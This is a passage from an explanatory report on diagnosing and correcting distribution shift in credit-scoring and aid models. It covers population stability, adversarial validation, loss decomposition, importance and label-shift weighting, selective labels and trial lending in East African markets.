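Switching from English to Swahili lowers the pass rate by 10 points on the salaried version, and switching from salaried to cash lowers it by 12 points in English. The model passes only 55% of the cash tasks in Swahili, compared with the 68% it would pass if the two effects simply added up. An operator who had tested only the salaried version in both languages would have expected 80%.

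When the model does worse on the cash version, the tester can change one detail at a time. Replacing only the street address with a landmark might not affect the loan advice, while replacing only the monthly salary with harvest income might make the model suggest monthly repayments again. The operator would then know to ask each customer when they receive income, and to test whether adding the answer to the prompt fixes the advice.

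## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

Suppose a lender's default rate is 7% among the borrowers its model was trained on and 16% in a new district. The lender may have taken on more people of kinds it already knew were risky. In that case it can retrain the model on its old records, giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the new ones. But the same kinds of people may also default more often in the new district. Reweighting won't fix that, because the old records only show how often such people defaulted elsewhere. The lender would need repayment records from the district, or an input its model lacks.

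Applying a general fix for distribution shift without first finding out which kind has occurred can make results worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction model designed for changing data on 14 datasets. The model made results measurably worse on three of them, and every shift that had been harmful before was still harmful.

Fully diagnosing a shift requires outcomes, which arrive slowly. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, so a lender may wait a year to find out who defaulted. Until then, the lender can only check whether the inputs have changed.

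### Comparing one input at a time

The population stability index (PSI) is close to an industry standard among lenders. The lender divides an input into groups and compares each group's share of the two populations:

PSI = Σ (dⱼ − tⱼ) · ln(dⱼ ÷ tⱼ)

Here tⱼ is group j's share of the training population, dⱼ is its share of the deployment population, and Σ is the sum over all groups. Suppose the lender sorts borrowers by how often they use mobile money. In the training population, 80% were very active and 20% less active, compared with 30% and 70% in the new district.

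- Very active: (0.3 − 0.8) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) = 0.49
- Less active: (0.7 − 0.2) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2) = 0.63

The PSI is 1.12. Lenders commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major change.

Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb have little statistical basis. With small samples, the rules raise false alarms. If a new branch has 100 applicants and divides them into ten equal groups, chance alone will push the PSI above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With large samples, significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. Among 100,000 borrowers, a fall in the very active share from 80% to 79% is far too large to be due to chance, but it gives a PSI of only 0.0006 and would hardly matter to the lender.

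A high PSI can also come from a change in measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every customer gains an enquiry, and many look riskier although nothing about them has changed.

### Telling training rows from deployment rows

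The PSI is calculated for one input at a time, so it can miss changes in how inputs relate to each other. Suppose that in both a city and a village, half the borrowers have a savings account and half receive weekly transfers. In the city, the transfers go to the borrowers with accounts, while in the village they go to those without. The PSI is zero for each input, even though the two inputs together are enough to tell which place a borrower came from.

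A classifier can do this with many inputs at once. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, set out the procedure:

1. Remove the repayment outcomes from both sets of records.
2. Label each training row 0 and each deployment row 1.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the inputs, and score it on rows it didn't train on.
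4. Calculate the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a random deployment row a higher score than a random training row, counting ties as half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two populations apart, and an AUC near 1 means it almost always can. With activity as the only input, the AUC in the example is 0.75. In the savings example it would be 1.

Before running the classifier, the auditor should remove any input that only identifies the place or time, such as a district code, a phone mast or the date of the application, because these would push the AUC towards 1 even if the borrowers were identical. If the AUC is still high, the auditor can check which inputs the classifier relies on most.

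The classifier can also find differences that don't exist. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, simulated two periods with the same distribution of inputs. The AUC should have been about 0.5 but was 0.644, possibly because the classifier had memorised some of the rows it was scored on. A simple safeguard is to run the same procedure on two random halves of the training data. If the AUC is also 0.64 there, an AUC of 0.64 in a new district is no evidence of a shift.

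### Repeating the test within urban and rural groups

A high AUC may mean only that the new population is more rural. Suppose 80% of training borrowers are urban and 20% of deployment borrowers are. Urban borrowers are alike in both populations, and so are rural ones. If the inputs reveal which borrowers are urban, the AUC will be 0.80. If the auditor then runs the classifier on urban and rural rows separately, each AUC will be about 0.5, because only the mix of urban and rural borrowers has changed. The old data already contain rural borrowers like the new ones.

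If the rural test gives 0.9 instead, the rural borrowers in the training data do not represent the new ones well. They may come from commuter villages near the capital, in which case raising their weight would make the model fit commuters better and do little for farmers. The auditor should also run the test separately within cash-heavy and mostly digital groups, since many urban traders deal in cash.

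Wang likewise checks the mix of customer groups before looking for differences within them. In one simulation, two groups swapped shares, from 70:30 to 30:70, while the model separated good and bad borrowers within each group as well as before. Overall separation, measured as the largest gap at any cut-off score between the shares of bad and good borrowers who score below it, still fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. After Wang reweighted the old sample to the new shares, only a 1.5% decline remained.

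### Why input checks can't measure the damage

A large change in inputs can be harmless or even welcome. If the district's share of very active borrowers had instead risen from 30% to 80%, the PSI would still be 1.12 and the AUC still 0.75. But if very active borrowers default less, the lender's losses would fall.

In real data, the size of an input change is only loosely related to its effect. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results for eight tasks from a business dataset, such as predicting payment terms or shipping point. In five of them, the inputs changed by the same amount on average, but the change in the model's accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 11.9 percentage points.

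These checks cannot reveal concept shift because they do not use outcomes. The PSI and the AUC in the lender's district are the same whether 12% or 16% of borrowers default.

Newer monitors that don't use outcomes have the same limitation. Nguyen and colleagues built one for tabular foundation models, which use a table of labelled examples to predict new rows without retraining. The monitor briefly adjusts part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new rows while staying correct on a set of known ones. This is easier when the new rows are unlike the known ones, so an unusually low error on the known rows triggers an alarm. The monitor raised fewer false alarms over harmless changes than most competing monitors and matched or beat them on harmful ones. But for the new rows it uses only the inputs and the model's own predictions, so it can't detect when the same inputs start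 to lead to different outcomes.

### Splitting a rise in defaults

Once loans come due, the lender can separate the two causes. Suppose it finds these default rates:

| Group | Training share | Training default | Deployment share | Deployment default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 80% | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| Less active | 20% | 15% | 70% | 19% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 7% | 100% | 16% |

The lender applies the old default rates to the new mix, which gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%. The default rate would have risen from 7% to 12% even if each group had repaid as before. It rose the other four percentage points, from 12% to 16%, because the relation between activity and default changed.

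Only those four points are model error. A model that predicts 5% for very active borrowers and 15% for the rest would have forecast 12% for this district. The lender might not want such risky borrowers, but the model would have predicted their higher risk.

The lender also has to rule out chance. If the true default rate were 12%, a sample of 100 loans would still contain 16 or more defaults about one time in seven. With 1,000 loans, a rate of 16% would almost never occur by chance.

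The split can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose very active borrowers still default at 5% and less active ones at 20.7%, which again gives 16% overall. In the new mix, the changed relation adds four points, as before. In the training mix, where only a fifth of borrowers are less active, it would add only 1.1 points, which leaves 7.9 for the change in mix. A lender that wants to fix its model for the new district should use the new mix. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use the same order in their general formula:

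E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is any measure of loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. E₀ is an average over the training population and E₁ an average over the deployment population. Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected losses for a person with given inputs in each population. The first bracket is the effect of the new mix, and the last term is the effect of the changed relation.

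An average can hide opposite changes, so Singh and colleagues test whether a model has got much worse for any sizeable subgroup. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth investigating. If the test finds such a subgroup, they look in a second round for the few inputs that might explain the decline. The lender's four-point overall rise could come from a large rise among farmers and no change among shopkeepers, in which case the lender would need new records only from farmers.

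### When the groups don't overlap

Suppose some borrowers in the district have never used mobile money, and the training data contain nobody like them. If 25% of them default, the lender can't tell whether the relation has changed for this group, because it has no earlier default rate to compare this with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value in this situation, so no amount of training data will settle the question.

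One proposed method matches people in the training population with similar people in the deployment population and compares outcomes within the pairs. This always gives an answer, but the answer can include differences that are not concept shift. Suppose the method matches less active borrowers, 15% of whom default, with people who have never used mobile money, 25% of whom default. It will count the ten-point difference as concept shift, even though borrowers without mobile money may always have been riskier.

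Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare relations only where the two populations overlap. They define a shared population that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is how common the input x is in training, q(x) is the same for deployment, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Inputs that appear in only one population get a weight of zero. In the lender's example, the shared population is 58% very active and 42% less active.

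The method needs enough local outcomes to measure the model's loss, though not enough to train a new model. With equal numbers of training and deployment rows, it works as follows:

1. Train the classifier described above to estimate π(x), the chance that a row with inputs x comes from deployment.
2. Weight each training row by π(x) and each deployment row by 1 − π(x). Both samples now resemble the shared population.
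3. Calculate the average loss in four samples: training, weighted training, weighted deployment and deployment.
4. Take the differences between neighbouring averages.

If the numbers of rows are unequal, a correction to the weights makes up for it. With default as the loss, the lender gets:

| Sample | Default | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.0% | | |
| Weighted training | 9.2% | 2.2 points | More people of a risky kind that is common in both places |
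| Weighted deployment | 13.2% | 4.0 points | Changed relation |
| Deployment | 16.0% | 2.8 points | More people of a risky kind that is rare in training |

The two increases from the mix add up to the same five points as before. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact division between them, but a large difference can help the lender choose a remedy. Reweighting the old records may be enough if the first increase is much bigger, but if the last is much bigger, the lender should collect outcomes from the kinds of people missing from its training data.

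Cai and colleagues tested this method on US census data, with models that predict whether someone has a job. They created some of the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis. One model's training data had too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop in accuracy to the mix of ages, and reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop to the lack of older people, and training on new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

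A third model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome. Cai and colleagues had left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A changed relation can therefore result from a missing input, and adding that input may cost less than collecting a new training set.

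The same thing can happen when a lender's only input is digital receipts, which understate village traders' sales. Adding survey data on the share of each trader's sales made in cash might make the relation stable again.

### Label shift in a fraud detector

A payments company trains a fraud detector in a city where 1% of payments are fraudulent. The detector catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. The company then uses it in a district where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent.

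| Per 100,000 payments | City | District |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frauds caught | 900 | 90 |
| Honest payments flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 48% | 8% |

The detector treats fraudulent and honest payments in the district exactly as it did before, but there is less fraud to find. Staff who investigate the alarms might wrongly conclude that it has stopped working. The company should lower the predicted probabilities and decide whether it still wants to act on alarms that are now less likely to indicate fraud. Retraining the detector to recognise new kinds of fraud would waste money.

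The alarms alone can't confirm this diagnosis. Suppose fraud is still 1% of payments, but the district's criminals use a new trick, so the detector catches only 9% of frauds. It will flag 90 frauds and 990 honest payments, so again 8% of alarms will be right. The total number of alarms will also be almost the same (1,080 against 1,089), but the detector will miss 910 frauds instead of 10.

To tell the two kinds of shift apart, the company has to investigate some payments that the detector did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine frauds if criminals were using a new trick, and probably none if fraud had become rarer.

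The lender can make a similar check on its 16% default rate. In training, 4 of every 7 defaulters and 76 of every 93 people who repaid were very active. If only the default rate had changed, those proportions would still hold, and 78% of the district's borrowers would be very active. Only 30% are, so label shift can't be the whole explanation.

### How often the relation changes

The best-known evidence on this question is WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. It uses five datasets of census and traffic records, mostly from the United States. The researchers tested models on states, cities or years other than the ones used for training, then used Cai and colleagues' method to break down the drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 cases, and in 87% of those, a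 changed relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for more than half of the drop.

A model predicting who earns more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. The same kind of change caused all of the loss for a model of taxi journey times moved from New York to Bogotá, but only 13% of the loss for a model of public health insurance moved from 2010 to 2017.

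Liu and colleagues think missing inputs are the main reason. Adding English proficiency as an input greatly reduced the loss in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the right input to add depends on where the model is used.

The 87% figure is not an estimate for lending or aid in general. Many of the 169 cases share a training state and outcome, so they amount to far fewer than 169 independent tests. The figure also leaves out cases with small losses, and none of the datasets compares salaried people with cash traders. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), a longer version of the paper, extended the work to eight datasets and again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift.

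Newer models still have this problem. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three US datasets. Performance generally fell, by up to 0.060 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The largest losses came in predicting high levels of lead in children's blood when household poverty differed between training and test data. Losses were smallest in predicting who votes when models trained on the rest of the country were tested on the South.

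Loza and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters most, but they label shifts by how they divided the data. Households at a different poverty level can differ both in their inputs and in how those inputs relate to the outcome, and the study doesn't separate the two. In the home-loan dataset, the comparison sample from the training population had only 278 people, too few to measure a small loss reliably. The study is good evidence that newer models still lose accuracy, but it doesn't update WhyShift's estimate of how often a changed relation between inputs and outcome causes the loss.

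A lender moving into a cash economy should expect some concept shift until local outcomes show otherwise, especially if its records leave out much of how people earn.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely shift | Confirming check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ, and people with the same inputs have the same outcomes | Covariate shift | Compare outcomes within groups that both populations contain | Reweight old records; if accuracy is already good enough, leave the model alone |
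| Many people have inputs that are rare or absent in training | Covariate shift with little overlap | Count the training rows that resemble them | Collect outcomes from those people |
| People with the same inputs have different outcomes | Concept shift | Split the loss, then look for subgroups where it is large | Add a missing input, or collect local outcomes and retrain |
| Far fewer alarms are right, but the detector catches the same share of true cases | Label shift | Investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged cases | Adjust the probabilities and the cut-off |
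| Zeros or blanks become more common | Missingness shift | Ask a sample of people for the true values | Mark the gaps, then correct the inputs |
| The classifier's AUC is near 1 because of one input | Possibly a change in measurement | Remove the input and run the classifier again | Correct how the system records that input |
| Results are worse in a small sample | Possibly none | Calculate how often chance would produce the difference | Wait for more outcomes |

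## Launching where no local outcomes exist

A lender entering a new market has no local loan outcomes to learn from. It has old loans from other markets with known outcomes, and it may have a partner phone company's records on people in the new market. It can adjust the data on its past borrowers to resemble the new ones and train a model on it. It can also make some small loans to find out who repays. Adjusting old data costs little, but it depends on assumptions that only local outcomes can test, so most lenders will need to do both.

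### Weighting old loans to resemble new borrowers

Importance weighting gives an old loan more influence if borrowers of that kind are more common in the new market. The weight for a borrower with inputs x is

w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

where q(x) and p(x) are again how common x is in the deployment and training populations. In the earlier example, very active users of mobile money make up 80% of past borrowers and 30% of borrowers in the new district, so each of their loans gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Each loan to a less active borrower gets 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5.

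To see why this works, let ℓ(x) be the average loss on people with inputs x, such as their default rate. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same in both places, so

average loss in deployment = Σ q(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x)

The last expression is a weighted average over past borrowers, so the lender can calculate it without local outcomes. With the old default rates of 5% and 15%, it gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 15% = 12%, the same as before. Any concept shift would make this estimate wrong.

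The lender can also use the weights in training, so that a mistake on a less active borrower counts for more. This changes the predictions only if the model is too simple to fit both groups. If a model gives everyone the same risk, its prediction would rise from 7% to 12%, but a model that already predicts 5% and 15% for the two groups would not change.

With dozens of inputs, the lender can't count how common each combination is, but it can get the weights from a classifier that tells deployment rows from training rows. If π(x) is again the estimated chance that a row comes from deployment, then

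w(x) = π(x) ÷ (1 − π(x)) × (training rows ÷ deployment rows)

With equal numbers of rows, 3 in every 11 very active borrowers come from the district, and 3/11 ÷ 8/11 is again 0.375.

The method fails when some local borrowers resemble nobody in the training data. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) formally state the requirement in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that any kind of person in the deployment population must also occur in training. If a fifth of the district's borrowers have never used mobile money and no past borrower was like them, the weighted average describes only the other four-fifths.

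A few similar people in the training data may not be enough either. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a classifier whose probabilities are almost exactly right can still produce weights that are far off. For example, with equal numbers of training and deployment rows, a row with a true 0.99 chance of coming from deployment should have a weight of 99, but a classifier that estimates 0.999 gives it a weight of 999.

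### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the lender depend more on a few of its loans. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted loans would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

Suppose the lender has 1,000 old loans, 800 to very active borrowers and 200 to less active ones.

- Sum of weights: 800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5 = 1,000
- Sum of squared weights: 800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5² = 2,562.5
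- Effective sample size: 1,000² ÷ 2,562.5 = 390

The margin of error on the 12% default rate is therefore just over three percentage points, compared with two for 1,000 equally weighted loans.

Extreme weights are much worse. If 999 loans have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is 112. If the classifier's small error raises that weight to 999, the effective sample size falls to 4. The lender should calculate this number before it trusts a weighted model. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for using it as a stability check.

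Weighting on inputs unrelated to repayment can shrink the effective sample further. Suppose borrowers are also divided between two phone networks, again 80:20 in training and 30:70 in the district, and the choice of network is unrelated to activity or repayment. Including it in the weights reduces the effective sample from 390 to about 152 without making the estimate any more accurate. Jiao and colleagues show that such an input can increase the variance even when the lender knows the true weights. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. This risks dropping an input that does affect repayment.

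The lender can also weight partially, by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights become 0.61 and 1.87, and the effective sample rises from 390 to 747. But the estimated default rate is then 9.3%, about halfway between the old 7% and the correct 12%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the lender doesn't know in advance, such as how severe the shift is and how badly the model fits.

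### When the future borrowers are unknown

Importance weighting requires the inputs of the people who will borrow. Before launch, the lender has at most the inputs of everyone who uses the phone company's mobile money service, and borrowers differ from other users.

*Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* (2018), a talk by Speakman of IBM Research Africa on work with Sridharan and Markus, addresses credit scoring in a new market with no repayment records. It uses three populations: mobile money members in the original market, the members there who chose to borrow, and members in the new market. Only the original borrowers have repayment records. The aim is to predict repayment in a fourth population, the members in the new market who will choose to borrow once they can.

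An invented example shows how the first three populations can be enough:

| Population | Very active | Less active |
|---|---|---|
| Members, original market | 70% | 30% |
| Borrowers, original market | 80% | 20% |
| Members, new market | 20% | 80% |
| Future borrowers, new market (estimated) | 30% | 70% |

In the original market, very active members are 80 ÷ 70 = 1.14 times as common among borrowers as among all members, and less active members are 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 times as common. If people in the new market choose in the same way, the ratio of very active to less active borrowers there will be 20 × 1.14 to 80 × 0.67, or 30% to 70%. The lender can then weight its old loans to very active members by 0.375 and those to less active members by 3.5, as before.

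The weak point is the assumption that people in both markets decide whether to apply in the same way. The new market may have fewer lenders, so people who would have borrowed from a relative in the original market may apply. The loan may also attract people whom every other lender has refused. If the inputs don't record those refusals, applicants will default more often than people with the same inputs did in the original market, and the weights can't correct for that.

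According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, Speakman and his co-workers used records from an East African country with well-established digital lending to launch a phone-based loan in another country in the region that lacked training data. This shows that such a launch is feasible, but not whether weighting improved the predictions.

In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) used data modelled on a commercial lender's records from two East African countries. They trained models on one country and tested them on the other, where they knew the true outcomes. The inputs included airtime use and the amounts of mobile money sent and received over six months. Coston and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each model ranked people by their chance of repaying.

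Coston and colleagues also looked at fairness between four groups, defined by sex and whether a person was under 35. Sex and age are protected attributes, which the law often bars lenders from using and sometimes from collecting. They proposed one method for when only the old market's records include these attributes and another for when only the new market's do.

The method for old-market attributes keeps each weight as close as possible to w(x), but limits how far the groups' weighted repayment rates can differ. The method for new-market attributes trains a model, compares the groups' average scores in the new market, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gaps. It then retrains and repeats.

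| Training | AUC in new market | Largest gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| On the new market itself | 0.658 | 14.5 points |
| On the old market, unweighted | 0.642 | 8.1 points |
| On the old market, importance weights | 0.639 | 7.2 points |
| Fairness weights, attributes from old market | 0.630 | 3.3 points |
| Fairness weights, attributes from new market | 0.639 | 4.4 points |

Importance weighting didn't improve the ranking of borrowers, but there was little room for improvement, since a model trained on the new market scored only 0.016 higher than the unweighted one. In a second test, on health spending in the United States, importance weighting lowered the AUC from 0.799 to 0.786. A lender should compare the weighted and unweighted models once local outcomes arrive, rather than assume the weighted one is better. Weighting may still make the estimated default rate more accurate,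 which AUC doesn't measure.

The fairness weights narrowed the gaps in approval with little loss of accuracy. But they are designed to make the groups' scores similar whether or not the groups repay equally. In the new market, women aged 35 or over had a repayment rate 9.2 percentage points higher than men under 35, so giving the two groups the same average score would hide a real difference in repayment.

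### Estimating a default rate from predictions

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, but label shift needs a different correction. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to correct for label shift using a model's predictions, without any local outcomes.

Take the earlier example of a city where 10% of borrowers default, and a simple model that flags anyone who buys airtime irregularly. Its confusion matrix, which sets predictions against outcomes, is as follows for 1,000 borrowers:

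| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 |

The model flags 60% of defaulters and 20% of people who repay. In a new district, it flags 32% of borrowers. Under label shift, the 60% and 20% still hold, so the district's default rate D must satisfy

0.6 × D + 0.2 × (1 − D) = 0.32

which gives D = 30%. For any number of outcomes, the general formula is

w = C⁻¹ μ

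C is the confusion matrix, with each entry expressed as a share of all training cases. μ is the share of deployment cases that receive each prediction, and w is each outcome's share of deployment cases divided by its share of training cases. In the example, w is 3 for default and 0.78 for repayment. Multiplying a flagged borrower's old odds of default, 1 to 3, by 3 ÷ 0.78 gives the correct local risk of 56%.

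The method assumes label shift, and it also requires that every outcome occurs in the training data and that the model's predictions differ between outcomes. The model doesn't have to be very accurate or give correct probabilities. The main alternative, maximum likelihood, needs correct probabilities, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). But a weak model magnifies chance errors. In the example, every percentage point of error in the share flagged becomes 2.5 points of error in the default rate. With only 100 local applicants, the estimate of 30% could easily come out anywhere from 7% to 53%. With 10,000, the margin is about two points either way.

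Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, ran simulations with 100 training cases and 100 deployment cases. They used the estimated weights to build sets of possible answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time, but the sets fell well short of that rate. They recommend calculating a range for each weight instead of relying on a single estimate.

Even with a huge sample, the lender can't tell whether label shift is the right assumption. Suppose instead that the district has more irregular buyers, who default at the same 25% as in the city, while other borrowers default at 5.3%. The model will again flag 32% of borrowers, but only 11.6% will default. The same predictions therefore imply a default rate of 30% under label shift and 11.6% under covariate shift.

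Lipton and colleagues suggest assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. That assumption may suit a model that predicts poverty, since poverty can cause a leaking roof. It is harder to defend for loans, because default happens after the lender records the inputs, though default and the inputs could still share a cause, such as an unsteady income.

### Old records that cover only approved borrowers

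A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan, so its old loans usually aren't a fair sample of how people in the original market repay, although we have treated them as one so far. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that lenders both train and evaluate their models on accepted applicants, so a model can look accurate without being tested on the full range of people who will apply.

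Suppose 500 people without payslips apply for loans at a bank branch. The loan officer approves the 100 she knows to be reliable, and five of them default. Of the 400 she turns down, 100 would have defaulted. The records show a default rate of 5% for people without payslips, but the true rate across all 500 would have been 105 ÷ 500 = 21%. A model trained on these records would approve such people freely in a new market, where no officer knows them.

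Importance weighting can't correct this, because the officer used knowledge that isn't in the inputs. It could help if she had relied only on recorded facts and approved at least some applicants of every kind.

A phone company in South America avoided much of the problem by offering credit to people with good credit records, bad ones and none, so that it could learn how risky different customers were. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied its customers as they moved from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each of them about $30 of credit. The data cover the 7,068 people who accepted, of whom 11% defaulted by paying more than 15 days late.

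Because the company hadn't screened out customers who looked risky, Björkegren and Grissen could test how well different scoring rules would have worked. They computed about 5,500 measures of phone use before the switch, such as whether calls followed a monthly cycle. Among people with credit records, models based on these measures had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models based on the credit records. The phone-based models did about as well for people with no credit record (0.63 to 0.77). Some of that accuracy came from patterns specific to the period. When they trained their standard models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the AUC fell from 0.71–0.76 to 0.60–0.63.

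The sample still excludes people who rarely used their phones, because the company made offers only to those who used them enough. Björkegren and Grissen couldn't obtain its exact rule. To imitate lighter users, they deleted calls and texts at random, and accuracy began to drop only when spending fell to around $1 a month. This shows the models can work with fewer records, but people who make few calls may also repay differently. Customers who don't pay their phone bill also lose their service, a penalty most loans don't have.

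### Making the first loans

A lender with no local repayment data has to start with a guess. It can use an expert scorecard, in which experienced loan officers assign points to characteristics they think predict repayment. A consultant told Mwesigwa and colleagues that this was "guesswork, but expert guesswork". A scorecard costs little and gives the lender a rule on the first day, but it can be badly wrong.

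Moonshot, the Nairobi startup that scores borrowers from their text messages, assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would be low-risk. Its first model used little more than total cash flow over six months and how much the outflows varied. The loans were for 500 shillings, about $4, so Moonshot expected someone with a cash flow of 1.5 million shillings to repay easily. Its data scientist recalled a repayment rate of "something like 20%".

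The data scientist's explanation was that people with high cash flow didn't mind small penalties, and that many had loans from five or six lenders and chose whom to repay first. That is plausible, but the study gives no repayment rate for people with low cash flow, who may have repaid just as badly. If Moonshot lent only to people with high cash flow, its own records couldn't show how the two groups compare.

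A lender can learn whether the people its scorecard rejects would repay by lending to a random selection of them, and at least one digital lender in Kenya has approved loans this way. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500-shilling loans. The lender approves the 400 with the best scores and 100 chosen at random from the other 600.

| Scorecard result | Applicants | Loans | Defaults | Weight per loan | Estimated defaults if all had borrowed |
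|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 400 | 400 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Reject | 600 | 100 | 30 | 6 | 180 |

Each randomly chosen borrower represents six rejected applicants, so the lender estimates that 220 out of 1,000 applicants, or 22%, would default, compared with 14% of the loans it made. Unlike the weights for a new market, these weights don't depend on an untested assumption, because the lender set the odds of selection itself. The 30 extra defaults cost at most 15,000 shillings, or about $120. The main danger is that staff override the random draw, which would bring back selective labels.

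The lender should sample more heavily from people unlike anyone in its old data, such as those who have never used mobile money. It needs about 100 loans to such people to estimate a default rate of 30% to within nine percentage points, and about 400 to halve that margin.

Repayment of small loans doesn't show who would repay large ones. Moonshot moved to gradual limits, which start low and rise as the borrower repays. If two people could each afford 20,000 shillings but one seems less likely to repay, the riskier borrower gets a smaller limit at first and can work up to the full amount. This lets the lender accept more people while risking less on each.

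When a lender raises loan limits gradually, borrowers can repay small loans in order to get a large one and default on it. A Kenyan bank also found that customers could raise their limits by moving more money through their accounts, so it capped how far a limit could rise. Gradual limits also mean that the lender only sees how large loans perform among people who repaid small ones. Randomly varying the starting limit among similar borrowers would help show whether loan size affects repayment.

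A low loan limit doesn't ensure repayment either. Kenya's government-run Hustler Fund starts new borrowers at 500 shillings for 14 days, and more than 68% of its lending is non-performing, according to Mwesigwa and colleagues.

### Harm to borrowers who default

A default that costs the lender $4 can do the borrower much more harm. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that by 2020, Kenya's credit bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than $2. A report cited in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* puts the total at 3.2 million. A Kenyan official said a listing lasts seven years. Some lenders have also publicly shamed defaulters.

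Innovations for Poverty Action notes that rigorous evaluations have found no negative effect of digital credit on the average consumer. This makes it less worrying to lend to people whom a scorecard would reject, some of whom will benefit. But an average can hide serious harm to the minority who default. At Moonshot's first repayment rate, about 800 of 1,000 trial borrowers would default, and reporting them all to a credit bureau would do far more damage than one would infer from the lender's loss of 400,000 shillings.

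The lender could waive penalties and bureau reports for its trial loans, but borrowers who learned of this might repay less often than under normal terms. The trial would then overstate the risk of the real product. The lender would do better to adopt a permanent rule against reporting or pursuing debts below a certain size, and to keep the trial loans below that size. That way, the trial would measure repayment under the same terms as later small loans.

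## Collecting local data and retraining

Once its trial loans come due, the lender has its first local labels, which are records with a known outcome. An aid agency gets its labels by interviewing households. Labels are expensive either way, so the operator has to decide how many to collect, where, and how to use them to change the model.

### How many labels

In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) matched survey answers to phone metadata in four countries. They trained models to predict an index of household assets, such as televisions and motorcycles, from about 2,000 measures of phone use.

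| Country | People surveyed | Sample | Correlation with true index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | National, by phone | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | The five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Togo | 4,345 | National | 0.59 |

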